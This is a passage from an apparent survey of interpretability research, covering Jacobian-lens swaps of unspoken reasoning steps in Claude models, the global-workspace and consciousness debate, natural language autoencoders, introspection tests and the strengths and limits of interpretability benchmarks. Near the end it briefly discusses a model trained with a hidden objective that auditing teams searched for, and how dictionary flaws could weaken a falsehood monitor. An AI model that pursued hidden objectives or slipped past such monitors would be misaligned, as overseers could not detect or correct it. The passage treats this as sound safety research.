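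For example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.6, 0.8, 5) is 3 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the 3 and the 1 while keeping the remainder gives (2.8, 2.4, 5).

### Reasoning steps that never reach the output

Gurnee and colleagues used this swap to test whether a model relies on steps it doesn't write down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared on the J-lens lists for the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

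They then used 50 questions that each required one unspoken step, and replaced that step with a random alternative of the same type. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

The model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the "ant" vector instead changed the answer directly, by containing a little of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same layers.

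The lens can also show the steps of a longer calculation. When Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. Sonnet 4.5 was given the line "The soldier marched into the night" and completed the rhyming couplet. "Fight" appeared on the list at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" at that point changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

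Different parts of a model can also use the same vector. Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. In a larger test of sixteen kinds of question, such swaps gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original concept's J-lens vector was weak, as it was for number words. The model may represent small numbers in some other way.

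### How much of an activation the words cover

A model has more tokens than dimensions, so sums of enough J-lens vectors could match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. "J-space" is their name for the set of points these sums can reach. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

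This small part seems to play a large role in reasoning. To test this without relying on the lens, the researchers averaged activations over several prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, such as China, and subtracted the average for all concepts. They split the resulting direction into its J-space part, which held about 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. In 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts redirected the answer 61% of the time, while swapping the rest did so 28% of the time. When they also held the J-space part fixed, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into it, swapping the rest redirected the answer only 6% of the time. These results agree with earlier work by Lampinen and colleagues, which showed that variance is a poor guide to what a network computes.

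Some information that a model uses doesn't appear in the J-space. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line as a position on a curve. In the newer experiments, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines in about the right place while no number words appeared on the J-lens lists. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, number words appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can apparently represent the same information in two forms, only one of which the J-lens detects.

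The lists can also include words that play no part in the current task. While Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared on the lists whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the swap didn't stop the model from continuing the passage in fluent Spanish when that was its task.

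The team also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. It classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage almost as well as before, but its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. The tasks that were almost unaffected may just be easier to do with damaged activations, so the swaps are better evidence than the removals.

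### The comparison with a global workspace

According to the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialized processes that run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does a similar job in a language model. The model can report the contents of the J-space, reason with them and use them for many purposes, while most processing happens elsewhere.

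Instructions can change the contents too. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared on the lists, although the model wrote only the sentence.

They also looked for the structure of a workspace. The lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, held abstract and lasting content in the middle, and switched to the next token in the last few layers. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which would help many parts of the model read them. About 25 vectors were typically active at once, but many overlapped in meaning. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any time.

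Gurnee and colleagues present this as evidence about access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Doubts about the finding

Nanda, who wrote the review at Anthropic's request, separates four claims. He accepts the scientific claim that models have a space for storing intermediate results, and the methodological claim that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can find it, with the Jacobian lens working better. He is somewhat persuaded by the pragmatic claim that the Jacobian lens is useful in practice, and has no strong opinion on the philosophical claim that the space is analogous to a global workspace.

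Nanda considers another explanation for why the swaps work. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. If so, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could combine a French component with a capital-city component, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, but swapping "Paris" should work about as well at the same layers. In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer in the middle layers, which counts against this explanation.

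Nanda and two junior researchers tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights, using a lens computed from only 25 prompts. The experiments involving several languages or typos replicated. Instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the setup had errors or Qwen is less capable. For two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the alternative explanation could be correct for Qwen. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

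The replication also found that on ambiguous text, Qwen's lists often contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Qwen normally recognized the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," but in one hand-picked example it praised the nutritional value of eggs after the researchers steered against these tokens. Nanda calls this result preliminary, but the method revealed a property no one had guessed in advance, which is the main reason to want such a method.

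The evidence for unspoken steps is therefore strong for Claude models and mixed for Qwen. The edit that changed Gemma's answer from Austin to Sacramento adds support from an open model, though "Texas" and "Austin" could be related in the same way as "France" and "Paris".

In *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise the separate question of whether the vectors form a single system. They distinguish a privileged set of representations from a privileged stream. The representations in a set might be available through separate mechanisms, some for arithmetic and others for creative writing. A stream would have shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. A full workspace, as the theory describes it, would also connect specialized modules. They find the evidence for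 a privileged set strong but want more evidence for a stream. The lens selects vectors that have large effects on later output, so finding that many parts of the model respond to them is weak evidence of a single system.

The most visible evidence for such a system is a plot that uses CKA to compare the arrangement of J-lens vectors between every pair of layers. For Sonnet 4.5, it shows an early, a middle and a late block. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that an outside analysis of open models found no such sharp three-part structure. Hoel warns that the analysis wasn't an exact replication, but Nanda's plot for Qwen was also less clean, with four or five overlapping bands. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that plotting only some of the layers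 makes them look sharper than they are. They also say they drew the line between the middle and late layers somewhat after the fact.

This criticism weakens the claim that language models in general have a distinct workspace stage. It matters less for the claim about unspoken steps, because a model could store "spider" between the question and the answer without a sharp boundary between groups of layers.

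### What the results imply about consciousness

Butlin and colleagues use the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. They consider the J-space results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the inside of language models. They remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness because language models differ from people in many ways that could matter for it.

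Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, are more willing to treat the two as the same thing. They helped develop the neuroscientific version of workspace theory, according to which being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace. They expect the supposed problem of explaining experience to disappear once scientists understand the processing in enough detail. But they also list differences between Claude and the brain. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations, and its activity doesn't sustain itself the way activity in loops between brain regions does.

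In their first draft, they also pointed out that a test for ignition was missing. Ignition is their term for the sudden change in brain activity when a stimulus is strong enough to reach the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Hoel describes this less dramatically, as the model committing to one interpretation of an ambiguous input.

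Hoel's main objection is that the Jacobian lens can't test a theory that equates consciousness with information available for report, because the lens is itself built from reportability. It measures how strongly an activation disposes a model to say a word. Scientists usually test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what people report. Under this theory, the predictions and the reports come from the same source and can't disagree, so the theory can't fail and therefore explains nothing.

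This is a good objection to using the results as evidence for a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't undermine the finding about representations. The swaps could have shown that the directions affecting what a model says play no role in its reasoning, and that all the intermediate steps are in the other 90% of the variance, but they didn't. Hoel doubts that reportability could exist without internal reasoning, but accepts that the study is informative about how reportable information may help with multi-step reasoning.

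Dehaene and Naccache suggest tests that rely less on report. In one type, an animal has to connect two events separated in time, which they think requires conscious access. In Anthropic's version, sequences that start with "violin" always end with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the two words were separated, but not when they were adjacent. This makes the comparison with the human workspace more specific, though it can't settle whether the model experiences anything.

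### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs or that eight spiders have legs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that produces whole sentences instead.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

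*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *z* is the verbalizer's description of *h*, and *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with the original activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty also discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point.

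At first, the verbalizer can't interpret an activation and writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries. To write each summary, Claude Opus 4.5 read the text up to a given token and described what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. This step alone explained about 30–40% of the variance in activations, and the full training raised this to 60–80%.

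The descriptions have some connection to what the model does next. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two resulting activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines made little sense.

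The edited description contained the word "mouse", so this could have worked just by promoting that word. In another experiment that avoids this problem, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering along the difference made odd answers more common, while steering with a random vector had a smaller effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although the model's behavior in this setup was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

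### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training objective rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are true. The two models could develop a private code in which, say, "cheese" means the subject is plural. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

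A readable description can also contain false details that help the reconstructor. For one text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description wrongly listed a particular chronicle as mentioned in the text, but that detail still pointed the reconstructor toward Korean history. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also add plausible guesses that go beyond what the activation contains.

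In practice, the share of false claims about the input stayed about the same during training while the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check against the text. They can't check claims about the model's plans or suspicions this way, so they have to use other methods, such as edits.

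An autoencoder may also miss what matters most. The J-space holds at most about a tenth of the variance in activations, so a description that lets the autoencoder reconstruct 80% of the variance could in principle leave out every step in the model's reasoning.

### Models' reports about their own states

The simplest way to put a model's internal states into words is to ask the model about them. But models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce plausible answers without access to their own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses four criteria to distinguish introspection from imitation. First, the description must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so meets only the first criterion. Third, the model must not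 get the answer by reading its own earlier output. Fourth, it must represent internally that it is in the state, not just be more likely to say a certain word.

To test this, Lindsey injected known concepts into a model's activations. For example, subtracting the activations for a control text from those for text in capital letters gives an "all caps" vector. Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and the other models did worse.

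In another experiment, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently used its earlier activations, and not just the text, to judge whether the word was intentional.

The J-space may help explain such reports. Gurnee and colleagues injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message. In its reply, the model wrote the word only when it reached the point of reporting the thought. They also disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at passing J-lens vectors from token to token. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, whereas disabling random heads in the same layers didn't lower it.

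This is good evidence that the reports depend on the injected state, but weaker evidence for Lindsey's last criterion, which Lindsey says the experiments support only indirectly. A model with one mechanism for detecting unusual activations and another for naming the most active concept might pass the test without any general ability to examine its own states. Hoel also thinks explanations other than introspection fit the data better after proper controls.

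A model that accurately reports a concept may still be unable to explain its own processing. Dehaene and Naccache point to an earlier Anthropic study in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually did.

Reports of experience are even harder to interpret, because there is no known injected state to compare them with. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the positions and layers they examined. After they removed the most active J-lens vectors, the models still wrote fluently about their processing but mentioned feelings and sensations much less. The same happened when the models described another person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support descriptions of experience in general, so this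 result is little evidence that the models were reporting their own experiences.

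## Benchmarks, and what they can measure about representations

Probes, dictionaries and lenses can give different descriptions of the same activation. In most of machine learning, researchers would compare such methods on a benchmark. Benchmarks have worked well for questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of correct answers about what a model's activations represent.

### How benchmarks came to organize machine learning

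The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was the main American funder of early AI research. It gave large grants to a few leading laboratories and mostly left them alone. Its program managers often couldn't follow the technical work. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) recounts that they judged it partly by whether a speaker looked nervous and how the other grantees reacted. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s after many ambitious projects disappointed.

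Speech recognition had lost most of its support earlier. In 1969, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985, the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a competition that would let the agency measure what it was paying for. Teams would build systems to transcribe recordings they hadn't heard before, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods.

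Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first competition in 1987 between two systems. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of explicit rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns probabilities from recordings. The statistical model beat the rule-based system narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams competed. According to one of the statistical model's builders, linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The competition scored systems by the share of words they got right. This measure was crude because it ignored which words mattered to the meaning, but it settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

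This format became known as the common task framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four parts: a prediction problem, a standard dataset divided into training and test examples, a metric and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to identify handwritten digits. The best systems are right about 99.87% of the time, getting 13 of the 10,000 test images wrong.

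Machine learning researchers outside speech recognition soon adopted similar methods. In 1987, the graduate student David Aha created a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how using datasets as benchmarks then became central to the field. The best-known case is the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017 and required systems to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet had the right category among its top five guesses for about 85% of the photographs, compared with 74% for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls this the widely acknowledged starting point of the shift to deep learning. Over time, according to Koch and Peterson, a record score replaced theoretical novelty as the main requirement for publication at leading conferences.

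### The case for benchmarks

The speech competition showed that many experts were wrong about which approach would work. A hidden test set also makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, because they can't keep adjusting a system to fit examples they haven't seen.

There is a statistical argument behind this. Let *f*(*x*) be a system's answer to an input *x*, let *y* be the correct answer, and let ℓ measure how far apart they are. The system's average error on *n* test examples is

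*R* = [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)] / *n*

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which *R* is a good estimate of the error on new examples from the same source. The test examples must be independent of the system, they must be independent random draws from that source, and there must be enough of them.

Shared tests also speed up research. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the pace of machine learning to a combination of public data, code that anyone can rerun, and open competitions. A researcher can often repeat another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then change one part to see if the score improves. Donoho thinks progress is noticeably slower in fields that have adopted only two of these three practices.

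In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway. He notes that researchers have constantly broken the statistical rules by putting test sets online and reusing them thousands of times. A system's accuracy often changes a lot from one dataset to the next, but the ranking of systems tends to stay the same. Systems that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally did better on ImageNet. The main systems of the ImageNet era also ranked in the same order on ImageNot, a dataset built to be different from ImageNet. So a benchmark can reliably show which method is better even if the score itself means little.

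Some researchers go further and doubt that a field guided by scores needs much else. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes the view that AI is an engineering discipline, and that engineers rely on concrete results, not on anything as vague as understanding. Potts disagrees, and compares this view to structural engineers deciding they don't need models of wind.

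### What critics say a score leaves out

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks made AI research productive, but they argue that benchmarks also produced an "epistemic monoculture", a field devoted to building ever larger deep learning models. Researchers valued accuracy most, and deep learning could improve it reliably with more data and computing power. They gave less weight to other values, such as being able to explain how a system works. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's conclusion that the safest career choice is to make small improvements to proven methods.

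Donoho's defense partly supports this criticism. He believes other methods would have improved similarly with the same investment. He also cites evidence that a more explainable and less resource-intensive design could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. If he is right, the field may have settled on deep learning partly because of who entered the competition that year.

A study of what researchers emphasize also supports this. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and recorded every quality the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of them and quantitative evidence in 85%. Researchers write papers partly to win over reviewers, so these figures suggest what researchers expect reviewers to reward. The evidence is indirect because the study didn't examine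 reviews. The newest papers in its sample are from 2019.

Scores can also be less exact than they look. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 1,000 random questions will typically be off by about

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percentage points, so a lead of half a point could easily be luck. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of test set and random seed can matter more than the reported improvement.

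A larger sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, one popular task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which should require reading both. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that models could often get the right answer on standard datasets for this task from only one of the sentences. Their scores were accurate estimates of how they would do on similar examples, but poor evidence that they could follow an inference.

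Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, see the same problem in claims about general abilities. Their title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that a finite set of pictures can't stand for vision in general any more than such a museum can stand for the world. They don't object to benchmarks for narrow practical tasks such as transcribing speech. The problem seems common in tests of language models. About half of the benchmarks reviewed in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* test abstract qualities such as reasoning without defining them clearly.

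Hardt adds that rankings have become less stable because newer benchmarks combine many tests. Suppose method A beats method B on two tests and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak methods that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, while B's is still 1.67, so B now leads although neither A nor B has changed.

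### Why representations are a difficult case

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and argue that any conclusion beyond the expected score needs additional assumptions, which researchers should state and test. For questions about representations, even the score is hard to compute, because the formula for *R* requires a correct answer *y* for each example. People can label handwritten digits by looking at them, but nobody can look at one of Gemma's activations and write down what it represents.

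A scoring rule also needs answers in a fixed form, but researchers disagree about whether the units of representation are neurons, directions or curves. The most valuable result may be a new concept, such as superposition, but a leaderboard only ranks answers to a question someone has already asked. Researchers can partly work around these difficulties. They have developed scores that need no answer key, taken answers from properties they can check, and built models with part of the answer built in.

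### Scores that need no answer key

The usual scores for a sparse autoencoder measure how well it reconstructs activations and how few dictionary entries it uses. Researchers can compute both for any model without knowing what the model represents. They plot reconstruction error against the number of active entries, called *L*₀, to see which design gives the best trade-off.

The fraction of variance unexplained can hide large errors, as the example of Qwen-2.5-7B showed, so researchers also check how well the model works with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. A common score is

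loss recovered = (*L*(deleted) − *L*(reconstructed)) / (*L*(deleted) − *L*(original))

where each *L* is the model's average loss at predicting text. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 if the activation is set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The score is 7.6/8, or 95%. But a loss that is 0.4 higher means that the model typically gives the correct token only two-thirds of its former probability, because *e*^(−0.4) is about 0.67. The score looks good mainly because deleting the activation does so much damage. OpenAI reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024) that running GPT-4 on reconstructed activations made it perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

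Neither score tests whether the entries make sense to people. Having people judge thousands of entries would take too long, so researchers use language models instead. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of when a neuron in GPT-2 XL is active. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A little over 1,000 of the more than 300,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Later researchers applied similar scores to dictionary entries, often by testing whether a model can use the explanation to pick out the texts that activate an entry.

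These scores measure how well a description predicts an entry's responses, not whether the network has learned anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the entries got explanation scores similar to those from trained transformers. A likely reason is that a random network still represents different words differently, so an entry can respond to one word and be easy to describe. The descriptions may be correct, but a high score isn't evidence that training produced the entry or that the model uses it.

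Hardt warns that language models used as judges are biased in their own favor. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Feature absorption

A dictionary can improve one of these scores by separating a model's features less well. The clearest case is "feature absorption", which David Chanin and colleagues named in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found an entry that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on some words that start with S, such as "short".

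For example, suppose a network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Since "short" starts with S, its activation is (1, 1), while the activation for "snake" is (1, 0), leaving aside whatever distinguishes it from other S words. Of the 100 words in a text that start with S, 20 are "short". One dictionary keeps the two features separate, while the other has merged "starts with S" into its entry for "short", so that entry points along (0.71, 0.71).

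| | Separate entries | Merged entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entries active on "snake" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Entries active on "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | merged "short" entry only |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average *L*₀ on the 100 words | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| S words that the S entry detects | 100% | 80% |

The merged dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly with its "short" entry at a strength of 1.41. It uses fewer entries on average, so it is sparser at equal reconstruction. The older sparsity penalty also favors the merged dictionary, for the same reason that it favored a single entry for a blue square. But the network in this example has a single feature for words that start with S, and the dictionary no longer has an entry that matches that feature.

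The encoder can easily produce this pattern. For an activation (*x*₁, *x*₂), the S entry only has to compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". This works because every case of "short" also starts with S, so the dictionary never has to represent the word without the letter. The same could happen with any general property and a special case of it, such as "animal" and "dog".

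Absorption is harder to notice than the merging in the blue square example, because the S entry is still in the dictionary and still activates only on S words. A researcher who reads the texts that activate it won't see the S words it misses, and an automatic explanation will probably score well too, because those missing cases are a small share of all text. In the same way, an entry that seemed to mark false statements could fail to activate on one kind of falsehood, which would be a serious flaw in a monitor.

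Chanin and colleagues detected absorption by training a linear probe to recognize a word's first letter. They then looked for words on which the probe succeeded, the main S entry was inactive and another entry compensated. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem. The test requires first-letter labels, which are easy to get, and it detects absorption that scores computed without labels had missed.

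### SAEBench and AxBench

SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines eight kinds of evaluation. Some are the scores for reconstruction and explanation, and others use properties that researchers can label. One measures absorption using the first letters of words. Another checks whether a few dictionary entries are enough to predict a concept such as the language of a text. A third starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender because the two were correlated in its training data. Researchers delete the entries most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions.

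Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity didn't reliably lead to better results on the other tests. The main example was Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training requires the first part of the dictionary to give a reasonable reconstruction by itself, which encourages it to keep general features intact. These autoencoders did slightly worse on the usual trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but much better on tests of how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts, and their lead on those tests grew with dictionary size.

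AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2025), compares autoencoders with other methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model toward it. For steering, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

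or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A method therefore can't score well by filling the output with the concept and ignoring the instruction.

The best method for steering Gemma 2 was asking it in the prompt to include the concept, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in the same year, after these did worse than linear probes on a practical task.

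AxBench's steering results are good evidence about how to control a model but weaker evidence about what it represents. A prompt can be the best way to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge and still reveal nothing about its activations. The detection results are more relevant, though autoencoders had a disadvantage. The difference in means used texts labeled for each concept, while the autoencoder used a single entry that an automatic label had matched to the concept. An inaccurate label would lower the autoencoder's score even if another entry matched the concept well. In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov showed that keeping only the entries with a clear effect on the model's output improved steering with autoencoders two- to threefold, making it competitive with some methods that use labels.

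A more general limitation of both benchmarks is that they test concepts researchers already had in mind. For a known concept with labeled examples, a probe or a difference in means is the obvious tool, whereas the main reason to train a dictionary is to find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Using the benchmarks to judge how well a dictionary does this requires assuming, in Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, that known concepts are representative of unknown ones. That assumption isn't absurd, since if a dictionary has no reliable entry for words that start with S, there is less reason to trust its entry for something obscure. But a dictionary could also fail on many familiar concepts and still lead a researcher to a few important new ones.

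### Circuits and the choice of unit

Other metrics concern the parts of a network that produce a behavior, which researchers call a circuit. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found 26 attention heads that, with the other heads' outputs replaced by averages, kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Researchers call this share the circuit's faithfulness. In a more general version,

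faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* measures performance on the task, and "empty" means that researchers have replaced every component.

The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a circuit must also be small to be informative. Faithfulness also depends on whether the activations outside the circuit are replaced with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt, and on whether the replacement applies to whole components or only the connections between them. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in 2024 that scores for the same circuit changed greatly with such choices, so a faithfulness of 87% is specific to the replacement method used.

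The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025), fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods fairly. One part scores methods for finding circuits by their faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. The other part scores methods for locating variables, such as the position of the repeated name in the sentence about Mary and John. Researchers use a method to divide an activation into neurons, directions or dictionary entries, and to select the units that supposedly hold the variable. They then swap the values of those units between two prompts and check whether the model's answer changes as it would if the units held the variable.

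This is a good way to handle the disagreement about units, because nobody has to settle it before running the test. A method that trains directions to match the known variable did best. Dictionary entries did no better than plain neurons, which is a poor result for a technique developed because neurons seemed to be the wrong units. As with AxBench, though, the winning method had the advantage of training on the variable in the test. MIB also depends on having the right hypothesis about the variables. If a model solved the task some other way, a method that found the real mechanism could get a low score.

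### Models with planted answers

The most direct way to know the right answer when testing an interpretability method is to build a model whose mechanism is known. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what each part computes. InterpBench, from 2024, instead provides small transformers trained to implement a chosen circuit, with weights that look more like those of ordinary models. MIB includes one of the InterpBench models. Both Tracr and InterpBench let researchers score methods precisely, but a method that recovers a tidy, human-designed mechanism may do worse on the mechanisms that ordinary training produces.

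Another approach trains a larger model to have a chosen behavior without specifying the mechanism. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists study to learn about other species. Model organisms can test discovery in a way that AxBench can't, because the searcher doesn't know what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams look for the hidden objective of a specially trained model, and some found it with the help of a sparse autoencoder. Such results have made interpretability methods look promising.

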